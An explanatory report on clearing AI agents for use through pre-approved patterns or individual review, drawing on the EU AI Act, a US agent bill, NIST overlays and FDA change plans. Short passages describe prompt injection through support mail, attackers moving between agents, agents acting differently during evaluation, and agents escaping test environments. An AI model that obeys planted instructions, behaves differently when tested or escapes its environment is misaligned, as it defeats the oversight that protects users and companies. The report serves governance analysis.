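# Pre-approved deployment patterns versus case-by-case review for AI agents

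## Two ways to clear an AI agent for use

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run routine office work, and somebody has to decide which agents may operate and with what powers. Under case-by-case review, a person or committee examines and decides on each proposed use separately. Under pre-approval, they examine a type of use once and write down its conditions, and every later use that meets those conditions goes ahead without a separate decision. Pre-approval ought to be faster, but it could let through a use that meets every written condition and is dangerous for a reason nobody thought to write down.

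### What there is to approve

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent, but the parts are much the same everywhere. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists written instructions, memory, a language model that does the planning, tools for acting on other systems, and controls. The controls include limits on what the agent can see or change and steps that a person must approve, and logs record what happened.

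A customer-support agent, for example, might read incoming mail, look up the account record of the customer who wrote, and draft a reply for an employee to read and send. The company has to approve the deployment, meaning one agent used in one setting, with its model, tools, data, permissions and human checks, even though thousands of others may well rent the same model. IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. The support agent has a narrow range of actions, since it can only read two sources and write drafts. An employee approves every outgoing message but not each thing the agent reads.

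Approving the model alone is not enough, because the same agent can work well in one place and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude an office vending machine to run. The first attempt lost money. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with newer models and a second agent acting as "CEO". The same system, moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Approving the agent as a product would have covered both offices. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, instead ties authorisation to one deployment in one workflow, so an agent product used in three workflows needs three authorisations.

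### The support agent with a pattern, and without one

A deployment pattern is a written description of a type of deployment, with the conditions that a deployment must meet to count as an instance. For the support agent it might run like this:

- The agent reads only the support inbox and the account record of the customer who wrote the message.
- Account records hold no payment-card numbers and no health information.
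- The agent cannot change a record, and it has no tool for sending messages.
- An employee reads every draft before sending it.
- The model and its version are on the company's approved list.
- The agent has no other tools and no connection to other agents.
- The system logs every read and every draft, and a named manager can switch the agent off.
- Any change to these facts suspends the approval until someone checks the deployment again.

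Once the company's security and legal staff have approved this text, the next team that wants a support agent needs only a match check, a short check that the deployment fits the pattern the team claims. Some conditions are easy to verify, such as whether the agent has credentials for sending mail, which a checker can see in the configuration. The condition that an employee reads every draft is much harder to confirm, and the checker will probably take the team's word for it.

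Without a pattern, a reviewer has to work out from scratch what could go wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses almost the same agent, one that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and its questions show roughly what the review involves. The reviewer asks what the agent can reach, and which outcomes would be irreversible or hard to notice. The reviewer also asks which low-trust inputs can influence the agent. The most obvious is incoming mail, since any stranger can write to a support address and plant instructions that the model then follows (security engineers call this prompt injection). Another question is what independent boundary limits the damage if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. The employee's approval limits what goes out, but as OpenAI points out, it does not undo a sensitive read, and data can still leave by another permitted path.

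The reviewer would also have to produce a record. The World Economic Forum proposes one in seven parts: the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, the controls that enforce the limits, the test evidence, the monitoring and change log, and the sign-offs with a renewal date. Developers, the team that wants the agent, and risk and legal staff all contribute. This is a modest amount of work when done once for a pattern, but repeating it for every support agent in a large company causes the delay.

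Case-by-case review takes longer, but it lets the company examine local facts. For example, staff may type free-text notes into account records, and some of the notes may mention a customer's illness. A team could truthfully answer that its records have no health field and pass the match check. Each employee may also have to clear four hundred drafts a day. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints in high-volume settings can turn into routine approvals, and a careless employee who opens every draft still more or less satisfies the condition as written.

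A good reviewer would catch both problems, but case-by-case review also lets some harmful deployments through, because reviewers get tired, disagree with one another and skip questions that a written list would make them ask. Their tests can also mislead them. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

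Both kinds of approval also become outdated. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which a company deploys an agent to sort support tickets, adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly checking its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up for actions that should need a fresh check each time, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A careful individual review on launch day would not have helped much if the company added the component a month later. The pattern for the support agent therefore ends with a condition about changes, and OpenAI likewise wants a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different execution environment.

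### Permission to launch and protection from liability

Inside a company, "approval" means permission to launch an AI agent, which has little to do with who is responsible if the agent causes harm. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes the rules its own IT department uses. Employees can build agents that only retrieve knowledge, such as internal documents, without advance review. Teams may build agents on "known lower-risk patterns". A custom agent bound for the company-wide catalogue goes through reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. An agent can pass all of these reviews and still harm a customer, and its internal clearance doesn't determine who pays. OpenAI tells its business readers that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome.

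In law, advance approval usually means some protection from liability. The strong form is a safe harbor, a rule that treats conduct as lawful if it meets stated conditions, without making other conduct unlawful. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), an article on law professor Susan Morse's work, gives the example of E-Verify, a US government service that checks whether a new employee may legally work. An employer who used it faces no penalty if the worker turns out to have been ineligible. Workers can also prove their status in other ways, such as with a green card.

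A rebuttable presumption is weaker, because the law assumes compliance only until someone proves otherwise. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* finds protections of several strengths in US state AI laws and bills. A Washington bill, for example, would give a rebuttable presumption to companies that deploy AI under a recognised risk-management framework. Fryc notes that courts already look to industry standards when they judge whether a company took reasonable care. So a well-regarded pattern could help a defendant even in a state with no safe harbor, but only as evidence.

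Software companies have a third arrangement, the paved road or golden path, which is a supported and already approved way to build and run software. In *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, Jason Chan, who led information security at Netflix, explains the idea by comparing a toll booth, which stops every car while someone decides whether it can go on, with a guardrail, which keeps cars on the road without stopping them. Paved roads are optional by design; Chan writes that if engineers had to use them, they would simply be requirements. A paved road supplies the working parts of a deployment, whereas a pattern specifies what the deployment must look like. For the support agent, it could be a template that contains no sending tool, so the match check would mostly need to confirm that the team has not altered the template. The consultancy BCG now recommends golden paths for agents to replace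 review boards and manual sign-offs that slow every team.

### Between the extremes

Most real schemes fall somewhere between full review and no review, and the EU's drone rules cover nearly the whole range. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the options for flights outside the low-risk "open" category. Under the most demanding option, the operator assesses the risk of its own flight, proposes safeguards and waits for the national aviation authority to authorise it. For common types of flight, EASA assesses the risk in advance and publishes a list of measures. The operator still applies, but both sides work from the standard list, so this is a pre-approved pattern with a check that the flight matches it.

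The "standard scenario" is lighter still. It is a form of self-attestation in which the operator declares that the flight fits the scenario. Under the rule text that EASA publishes, the operator may start once the authority has verified that the declaration contains all the required elements and confirmed receipt. The authority does not determine whether the declaration is true. The operator must report any change to it without delay. At the far end of the range, the authority assesses the operator's organisation and can let a sufficiently mature one authorise all its own flights.

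Review by risk tier sorts deployments among these methods. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* proposes four lanes. The choice of lane depends on the possible damage, whether the company has seen a similar use before, and whether safeguards already exist. The self-service lane takes hours and might cover at least 75% of requests. Up to 20% would get a quick check against known safeguards, which takes days, and 5% to 15% would get a full review by a mixed group of experts. The last lane is for prohibited uses. These figures are the consultancy's estimates, and it gives no measurements to support them.

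In BCG's examples, extending an existing customer-service chatbot to a new product line, with automatic drafts of call summaries, belongs in the lane that takes days. An agent that changes customers' account settings without human approval, using a newly adopted model and outside data, is prohibited. Presumably, a company's first support agent would get a full review because it is new, and its fifth would get a quick check.

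The EU's AI Act also sorts AI systems into tiers, based on their intended use and its risks. Gardhouse and colleagues think this fits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch. The same objection applies to any tier or pattern that a company assigns once and never revisits.

### Two questions of fact

The case for pre-approval depends mostly on whether it saves time and raises adoption, and on whether it lets through more harm than individual review would.

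The useful measure of speed is the time from a team's first request to a working deployment, compared across similar deployments under each method. It should include the hours spent writing and updating the pattern, and the hours teams spend changing their plans to fit it. Adoption means agents that people actually use. Measuring it properly also requires some count of the projects teams abandoned while waiting and the projects they ran without telling anyone. BCG expects teams stuck behind a slow review to run such undisclosed projects.

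Pre-approval could also discourage the use of agents that fall outside the approved patterns. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special-education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. According to Texas Law, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6% over the next decade because administrators treated the safe zone as a limit. Organisations might similarly avoid an agent that fits no pattern, even if no rule forbids it, because nobody wants to be responsible for allowing it.

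Harm is harder to measure. Comparing incidents among pattern-approved and individually reviewed deployments would be misleading, because simple, low-risk agents are the most likely to fit a pattern. The pattern group would look safer even if the match check did nothing. Chan's suggestion for paved roads, to test whether teams that adopt them have fewer security problems, has a similar problem, since careful teams may be the first to adopt them. A better method would be to also give a full review to a random sample of deployments that passed the match check, and count the serious problems that only the full review finds. Planting known flaws in test applications would then show how many the reviewers miss.

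Companies tend to collect easier measures. Microsoft lists enablement velocity, renewal velocity, agents in compliance and time to fix noncompliance. The velocity figures relate to speed, but compliance means conformity with policy, and the support agent whose free-text notes mention illness might still count as compliant.

The number of approvals alone is a worse measure. Suppose a company approves 40 support agents in one year by individual review and 200 the next year under a pattern. Some of the 200 may be agents that teams were already running unofficially, and others may sit unused, so adoption may have grown less than fivefold. If 2 of the 40 and 6 of the 200 leaked customer data, the leak rate fell from 5% to 3%, but the number of leaks tripled. These figures don't show how many of the six leaks individual review of the same 200 applications would have prevented.

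## Pre-approval schemes written for AI systems and agents

Most public schemes for approving AI systems in advance are bills, drafts, or laws whose main duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no data yet on how quickly they approve systems or how often they miss harms. Their texts do show what would be approved and by whom, how much the approval would count in a dispute, which changes would end it, and whether it would still apply when several agents work together.

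| Scheme | What receives approval | Who approves | Protection | What ends it | Agents used together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | A company that offers agents to consumers | The company attests; a regulator or certifier evaluates | Access to large platforms; with certification, a rebuttable presumption of compliance | Breach of duties or loss of certification; no rule on technical changes | Limits on passing a user's authority to another company's agent |
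| Control overlays (US standards institute) | Nothing; organisations may adopt the controls | Nobody | None | Not applicable | An overlay for multi-agent systems, planned |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US bill) | Nothing | Each organisation controls its own agents | None | The organisation can revoke access at any time | Standards on agents' interactions |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | Usually its provider, sometimes an outside body | Presumption of conformity for providers that follow harmonised standards | A substantial modification | No separate procedure |
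| Predetermined change control plans (US medical devices) | Future changes to one device | The Food and Drug Administration | No new application for the listed changes | A change outside the plan | Joint effects of the planned changes to one device |

### Registration for consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the US proposal closest to pre-approval for agents. It covers agents that act for a consumer on other companies' websites, such as by shopping, booking travel or running a social media account. Any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to admit these agents on the same terms as the user. Tech Policy Press, in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares this requirement with the 1968 Carterfone decision, which made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. Because connecting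 an AI agent is riskier than connecting a telephone, a company offering one would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The two versions seem close. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that analysed the introduced bill, describes the same registration, the same duties that users cannot waive and the same effect of certification as in the draft. The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists 25 pages, the same length as the draft, and shows that the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. The finer provisions discussed below, such as the deadlines, are those of the June draft.

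Under the draft, a provider must register before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation. The FTC or a recognised certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't require the agent to wait for that evaluation. On the most natural reading, a company could attest on March 1, start operating the same week and hear from an evaluator in late August. The FTC could write rules that make agents wait for the evaluation, but a new provider might then wait six months, which would remove most of the speed advantage.

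A brochure from Warner's office, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), describes a registry "swift enough to approve innovative user services" that could also curtail bad products quickly. The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* adds that registration would guard against malicious apps posing as helpful software, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that harvested Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation alone would probably not have stopped that app, since a developer who deceives users can deceive a regulator too. It would have given the FTC a named company to remove from the registry and fine, and the draft counts every affected user as a separate violation. The threat of these penalties is a real deterrent, but the FTC could impose them only after the harm had occurred.

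It is also unclear what the FTC would evaluate. Under the draft, the provider registers and the FTC evaluates the registration, but according to the summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, the FTC evaluates the registered agents. The difference matters if a company registers with a shopping agent and later offers a second agent that moves money. One registration appears to cover both agents, which is even broader than approving a single agent for every setting.

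The draft would let the FTC create something much more like a deployment pattern by setting specialised terms for agents in particular commercial settings. The terms would take into account the risks to privacy, money and personal safety, and could cover how much access a user can delegate. Terms for personal finance could allow an agent to read balances and prepare a payment but not send one. Providers would then know in advance what kind of finance agent is acceptable. The draft contains no such terms, and the FTC would not have to write any.

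### What certification would prove

A provider could strengthen its position by getting a certificate. The FTC may recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically assess agents against them. A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its legal duties, and the FTC must consider the certificate in any related proceeding. Senator Mark Warner's office expects certifiers to "accelerate pre-vetting".

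The duties are broad. An agent must not cause reasonably foreseeable harm to its user or act against the user's reasonable expectations, and it must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. A certifier has to turn these duties into things it can test. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a materially more expensive room than expected. A certifier could check that the agent asks for confirmation above a price limit, but somebody has to choose the limit, and $400 may be reasonable for some travellers but not others. If the agent stayed under the certified limit, the FTC would presume that it had complied, and would need evidence that a prudent person would have asked first.

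The draft tries to keep certifiers independent by barring the FTC from recognising any that a single provider or large platform owns or controls, or that get most of their revenue from one such company. A certifier that earned 40% of its income from one agent company, 35% from another and 25% from a third would pass the revenue test, although all its income came from companies it certifies. Three clients who can each leave for a more lenient competitor may put as much pressure on a certifier as one owner would. A certifier's written standards must meet or exceed the statutory duties, but that wouldn't stop it from testing leniently.

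The scheme's weakest part for agents is probably how it handles changes to them. The FTC can deregister a provider if the provider or its agent has violated the duties, and a certificate lasts only while it is in good standing. But neither the registration nor the certification provisions require a new review when a provider replaces the model, adds a tool or connects a new source of data. The periodic assessments might catch such a change, but the draft sets no interval for them. The support-agent pattern is stricter because it includes a condition about changes, and the FTC could add a similar one by regulation.

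Platforms would still review registered agents individually. They must set their own privacy and security standards for agents, to the extent needed to address a threat to the platform or its users' data, and may refuse an agent that fails them. A platform that refuses an agent must explain why to the provider and the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. An agent that works on ten large platforms might register once and then face ten security checks. These checks would take time, but reviewers who know each platform might notice problems that registration missed.

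### Passing authority from one agent to another

One rule in the draft directly addresses agents that work with other agents. An agent may not transfer a user's authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has authorised the transfer expressly, specifically and revocably, and the recipient is subject to the same duties. Suppose a travel-booking agent books a flight and then wants another company's agent to book the hotel with the same payment card. The user would have to agree to that specific transfer, and the hotel agent would have to owe the user the same duties as the first agent.

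This rule is a sensible control on hidden subcontracting, but it may not apply when one provider passes a task between two of its own agents, since the words "operated by another entity" may limit the whole phrase. Large providers may well run several specialised agents behind one product, so much joint work between agents could fall outside the rule.

The rule also doesn't cover harm that involves no transfer of authority. The draft lets a user appoint more than one agent, so a user might have a budgeting agent that cancels subscriptions nobody has opened for a month and another agent that stores the household's tax records with one of those services. If the budgeting agent cancels that service, the records disappear, even though both agents had valid authority, followed their instructions, and transferred no authority to each other. This is a combination failure, meaning harm that arises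 when separately approved parts are used together. A certifier that tested each agent alone would have had no reason to find it.

An agent can also influence another by writing text that the other reads. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to adapt their content to influence shopping agents, and notes that bad actors may try to get these agents to make unauthorised purchases or disclose private data. The result would be much the same if a seller's agent wrote the text, and the rule on transfers would not apply because the shopping agent would have kept its authority.

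### Federal security standards without an approval

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned control overlays for AI agents, which are closer to deployment patterns in form, though not in legal effect. An overlay draws on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. It selects the controls that matter for one type of system, adapts them and fills in their settings. For example, a general control might require an organisation to review access rights but let it choose how often, and an overlay could set the interval for agents. A company with a finished overlay would have less to work out for itself.

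NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the project's home page, lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The title dates from October 20, 2026, after an executive order of September 29 told federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The project's term "AI agent systems" became "SI agent systems", but the technical plan appears unchanged.

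NIST had published little of it by then. The agency published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications, in January 2026. The home page lists no draft for either kind of agent. NIST had aimed to issue a first public draft early in the federal fiscal year that began in October 2025, taking one use case at a time. In January 2026 the publications list for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) contained only a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that predated the project.

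The split between single-agent and multi-agent systems still suggests that NIST thinks coordination needs its own controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single-agent system as one that plans, adapts and executes tasks with limited human supervision, and a multi-agent system as several agents that also coordinate their actions. Digital Health Insights, reporting on the plan, gives workplace assistants and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The split is harder to apply if a company clears a coding assistant and a support agent separately as single agents, and somebody later lets them exchange messages. A good overlay would have to define when two single agents become one multi-agent system, and require a new check at that point.

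Even when finished, the overlays would give no approval or protection. NIST says that using them is optional and that organisations can adopt as many of the suggestions as they like. NIST would not check whether a deployment follows them, and a company that implemented every control would gain, at most, some evidence that it had taken care.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write more standards. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September 2026, after agents escaped their test environments that summer. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the announcement from Gottheimer's office, lists standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, watching for data theft or behaviour outside approved limits, and revoking an agent's access. Verification would have to rest on more than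 "a vendor's word", which is stricter than the self-attestation in Warner's draft.

The bill does not create an approval, but it would help with any pattern, because an agent can be checked against a pattern only if someone knows the agent exists. According to Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, most organisations have no reliable way to tell how many unauthorised agents run on their systems. An accurate inventory would show a company which agents entered through a pattern, which through individual review and which through neither. It would also provide the denominators for the comparison of leak rates described earlier.

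Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A voluntary standard can become an entry condition this way, at least for companies that want government work. NIST would have one year from enactment to produce the standards. That deadline seems optimistic, because the project page for NIST's overlays had no agent draft fourteen months after the concept paper.

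### The EU AI Act's presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act, which is already law, has a well-developed form of advance approval, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The support agent that drafts replies would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants probably would be, because employment is another of the eight areas.

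The provider of a high-risk system has to show that the system meets requirements such as those on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed areas, the provider does this assessment itself. Following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, can make this easier. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that conforms to a published harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the standard for the job-applicant agent covered logging but not human oversight, the provider would have to show some other way that the agent met the oversight requirements.

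The presumption therefore depends heavily on who writes the standard. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers' discretion under the Act and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the constraints on agents. While a lenient certifier harms the people who use the agents it certifies, a gap in a harmonised standard would carry over to every provider that follows it, across the EU.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the provider can describe future changes in the original assessment, and those changes do not count as substantial. This rule works fairly well for new model versions. If the provider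 of the job-applicant agent planned to update the model twice a year and described the tests that each update must pass, it could make those updates without a new assessment.

The rule works less well when an agent's behaviour changes without anyone modifying the product. An employer might give the same applicant-ranking agent access to a new internal database, or connect it to a scheduling agent from another supplier. Either step could be seen as modifying the system or just using it. Gardhouse and colleagues trace such problems to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that the model provider, system provider and deployer have clearly separate roles. When two agents are connected, each supplier may reasonably consider its own assessment still valid, even though no one has assessed the agents together.

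Companies also have to know whether the rules apply to them. In *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the drafts of the Act then being negotiated. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

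These figures are from March 2023, before the Act was final and before companies used agents widely. The final law also changed the classification rules, so 40% is not a good estimate for today. But some of the difficulty clearly remains. In its comments on the Commission's draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, still asked for examples from each sector and clearer definitions of terms as basic as "safety component" and "malfunctioning". The sorting step is the Act's equivalent of a match check, and it saves little time if a large share of applicants need a lawyer to complete it. The uncertainty can also lead a cautious company to treat an unclear system as high-risk and do unnecessary work, or a bolder one to assume the system is low-risk and skip the assessment.

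There is no record yet of how the presumption works for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the obligations for these systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Approving future changes and loosening review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves some changes in advance, and Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022. The maker of an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

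The plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, for example, might let the maker retrain it on images from additional scanner models, provided the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application. In its guidance, the FDA also asks the maker to consider how the planned changes affect one another and their combined effect, since updates that are harmless individually could be harmful together. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to testing a combination, although it covers successive changes to one device, not several devices working together.

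The same idea would apply to some changes to agents. A company could pre-approve a move to a newer version of the same model, if the new version passes the old version's tests. A new tool is much harder to plan for. The stroke software has a fixed task and known right answers, so its maker can measure whether an update made it worse. But giving the support agent a tool for issuing refunds creates ways to fail that the old tests never covered.

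A regulator could also mix the two methods by loosening supervision in stages. For example, a state might let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The state would review this deployment individually, but supervision within it would move from approving each patient's prescription to advance permission with spot checks.

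If the AI makes a serious mistake for one patient in 200 and the physician catches every mistake, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, the strictest stage, is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%. Over 500 patients, the chance falls to about 8%. With 95% confidence, a clean record for 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 3%, and a clean record for 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%.

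Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, where the short list of treatments keeps the worst outcome fairly mild. Success with acne would not show that the same limits suit other medicines, especially drugs with dangerous interactions. The timing of the checks also matters, because the physician can stop a bad prescription for the 90th patient but learns of one for the 200th only after the AI has issued it.

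### Who answers for an approved agent

The Federal Trade Commission's position is that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and in September 2026 US officials rejected the idea of exempting AI labs from liability. A good argument for keeping companies liable is that it gives them a reason to look for risks that a pattern doesn't mention. For example, if a pattern mentions only health fields, a company that would have to pay for a leak still has a reason to ask whether staff type illnesses into free-text notes, while a company with a complete exemption could do only what the pattern says.

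Officials can oppose both an exemption and new rules. Sabin reports that US officials pressed other governments at a G20 meeting in early September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. A government that opposed both would leave each company to decide which agents are safe, and would let courts and enforcement agencies deal with the failures. Companies could move quickly, but a cautious company would get no assurance from the state that it had done enough.

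Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would go further in protecting developers. It offers them a safe harbor from lawsuits if they disclose their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Disclosure would help the professionals who use a model judge its limits, but it does not establish that a particular deployment is safe. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish risk reports, and federally certified organisations would audit whether they had met the transparency requirements, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those audits also concern the developer and its models, so a company building a support agent would still have to review its own use.

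Certification under the AI AGENT Act leaves much responsibility in place. The presumption can be rebutted and covers only the duties in the Act. Users cannot waive those duties, and a provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The draft would override state law only where the two are inconsistent, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive, with the certificate serving as evidence of care.

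The draft bill does not say who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no rule for dividing such losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, and doubts that existing rules on unauthorised payments fit well. The bill gives the question to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or mistakes by agents. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to settle security, logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers. Lawyers will have to negotiate many of those terms with each supplier separately, even for agents that a certifier has already approved.

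## Theory: when advance approval should beat individual review

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines when it is better to decide in advance what the law requires. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets the requirement before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court to work it out afterwards. Rules typically take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

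A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often and the right answer is much the same each time. A deployment pattern is a rule in this sense. Case-by-case review works more like a standard, even though the reviewer decides before launch, because a team learns what the reviewer will accept only after it has designed the agent. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. A team that reads "no tool for sending messages" will leave the tool out from the start, but a team told only to make its agent "reasonably secure" may build the tool and then have to remove it.

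Kaplow treated a rule's level of detail as separate from the timing of the decision. A pattern written in advance can be more detailed than the test a tired reviewer applies. Its disadvantage is that the writer has to foresee problems, such as the support agent's free-text notes, before seeing a deployment that has them.

### Harm and variety

Permits raise the same choice. A general permit allows a whole category of activity until the agency objects, while a specific permit allows one applicant to act only after the agency has studied and approved the individual case. Biber and Ruhl (2014) wrote *The Permit Power Revisited* in response to the law professor Richard Epstein, who had called permitting a "racket" for administrative abuse. They argued that general permits could ease many of his concerns.

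In a condensed version of the article, Biber and Ruhl (2016) base the choice on how much harm the activity risks and how much one instance differs from the next:

| | Instances much alike | Instances differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | General permit | Something in between |
| High risk | Something in between | Specific permit |

To count as low risk, a deployment pattern must have low cumulative risk as well as low risk in each instance, because small exposures add up across AI agents. One support agent keeping a temporary copy of customer records may be acceptable, but 200 such copies give a thief many more chances to steal the records.

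Biber and Ruhl then list seven reasons to move from the default towards general permits:

- Specific permits would shut out small businesses, which feel the fixed costs of paperwork most.
- The agency doesn't need new information about each instance.
- Tailoring the terms to each case is unnecessary or impracticable.
- Political resistance to specific permits could sink any regulation at all.
- The enforcement advantages of specific permits are unnecessary or too costly.
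- Public participation and other checks on officials are unnecessary or impracticable.
- The administrative burden would be excessive.

They say one reason alone is usually not enough, especially if it is political resistance. By this test, a complaint that review takes too long would not justify a pre-approved pattern for agents that are risky and very different from one another.

Reviewing each agent individually is worthwhile only if the reviewer can tailor the terms in a way that matters. If every support agent carries the same risk whatever terms a reviewer sets, 200 reviews will all produce the same answer, and the company might as well decide once whether to accept the risk.

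With individual permits, the agency also learns who is doing what, and it can add up the applications to see where harm is building. A general permit with no reporting requirement provides none of this information. Biber and Ruhl describe a middle course, the notice of intent, in which an operator reports a planned activity and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. They also note that the agency can pull a particular project out of a general permit and examine it, but cannot do this with an exempt project. A company that uses pre-approved patterns would be wise to keep the power to examine particular deployments, and to record each deployment so that it can use that power.

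### The break-even point

Suppose writing a pattern takes F days of staff time, one full review takes r days, and checking whether one deployment matches the pattern takes m days. Reviewing N deployments separately takes rN days, while writing the pattern and checking N deployments against it takes F + mN days. The pattern saves staff time once N exceeds F/(r − m).

Suppose F is 300 days, r is 10 and m is 1. These numbers are illustrative, though permit records contain real ones for other fields. Each use of the pattern saves 9 days, so by the 34th deployment the total saved exceeds the initial 300 days. In the first year, a company with 200 deployments would spend 2,000 days on separate reviews or 500 days on the pattern and its match checks, a difference of 1,500 days.

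Now suppose that pre-approval also lets through one percentage point more bad deployments than full review would. That means two more among the 200, and the gain is gone once each costs 750 days of staff time or the equivalent in money. A data leak that kept three people busy for a working year would cost about that much. The same calculation for other volumes gives:

| Deployments in the first year | Staff days saved | Extra bad deployments | Cost of each that cancels the saving |
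|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 0.34 | 18 days |
| 100 | 600 | 1 | 600 days |
| 200 | 1,500 | 2 | 750 days |
| 1,000 | 8,700 | 10 | 870 days |

The last column never rises above 900 days, which is r − m divided by one percentage point. Higher volume spreads the time spent writing the pattern over more deployments, but it also brings proportionally more bad deployments. If each extra bad deployment does more than 900 days of damage, case-by-case review is better at any volume. This is probably the model's most useful result, since volume is the obvious argument for pre-approval.

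Variety reduces the saving because some applications fail the match check and then need a full review as well. If only 60% fit the pattern, it saves an average of 5 days per application. The break-even point rises from 34 applications to 60, and the first-year saving at 200 applications falls from 1,500 days to 700. If only 10% fit, the match checks take as much time as the pattern saves, and the company never recovers the time it spent writing the pattern.

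Frequent change also reduces the savings. If new models and tools force the company to rewrite the whole pattern every three months, it spends 1,200 days a year on writing and saves only 600 overall. The savings therefore depend on how many deployments use a pattern before it becomes outdated, which may be far fewer than the company's total.

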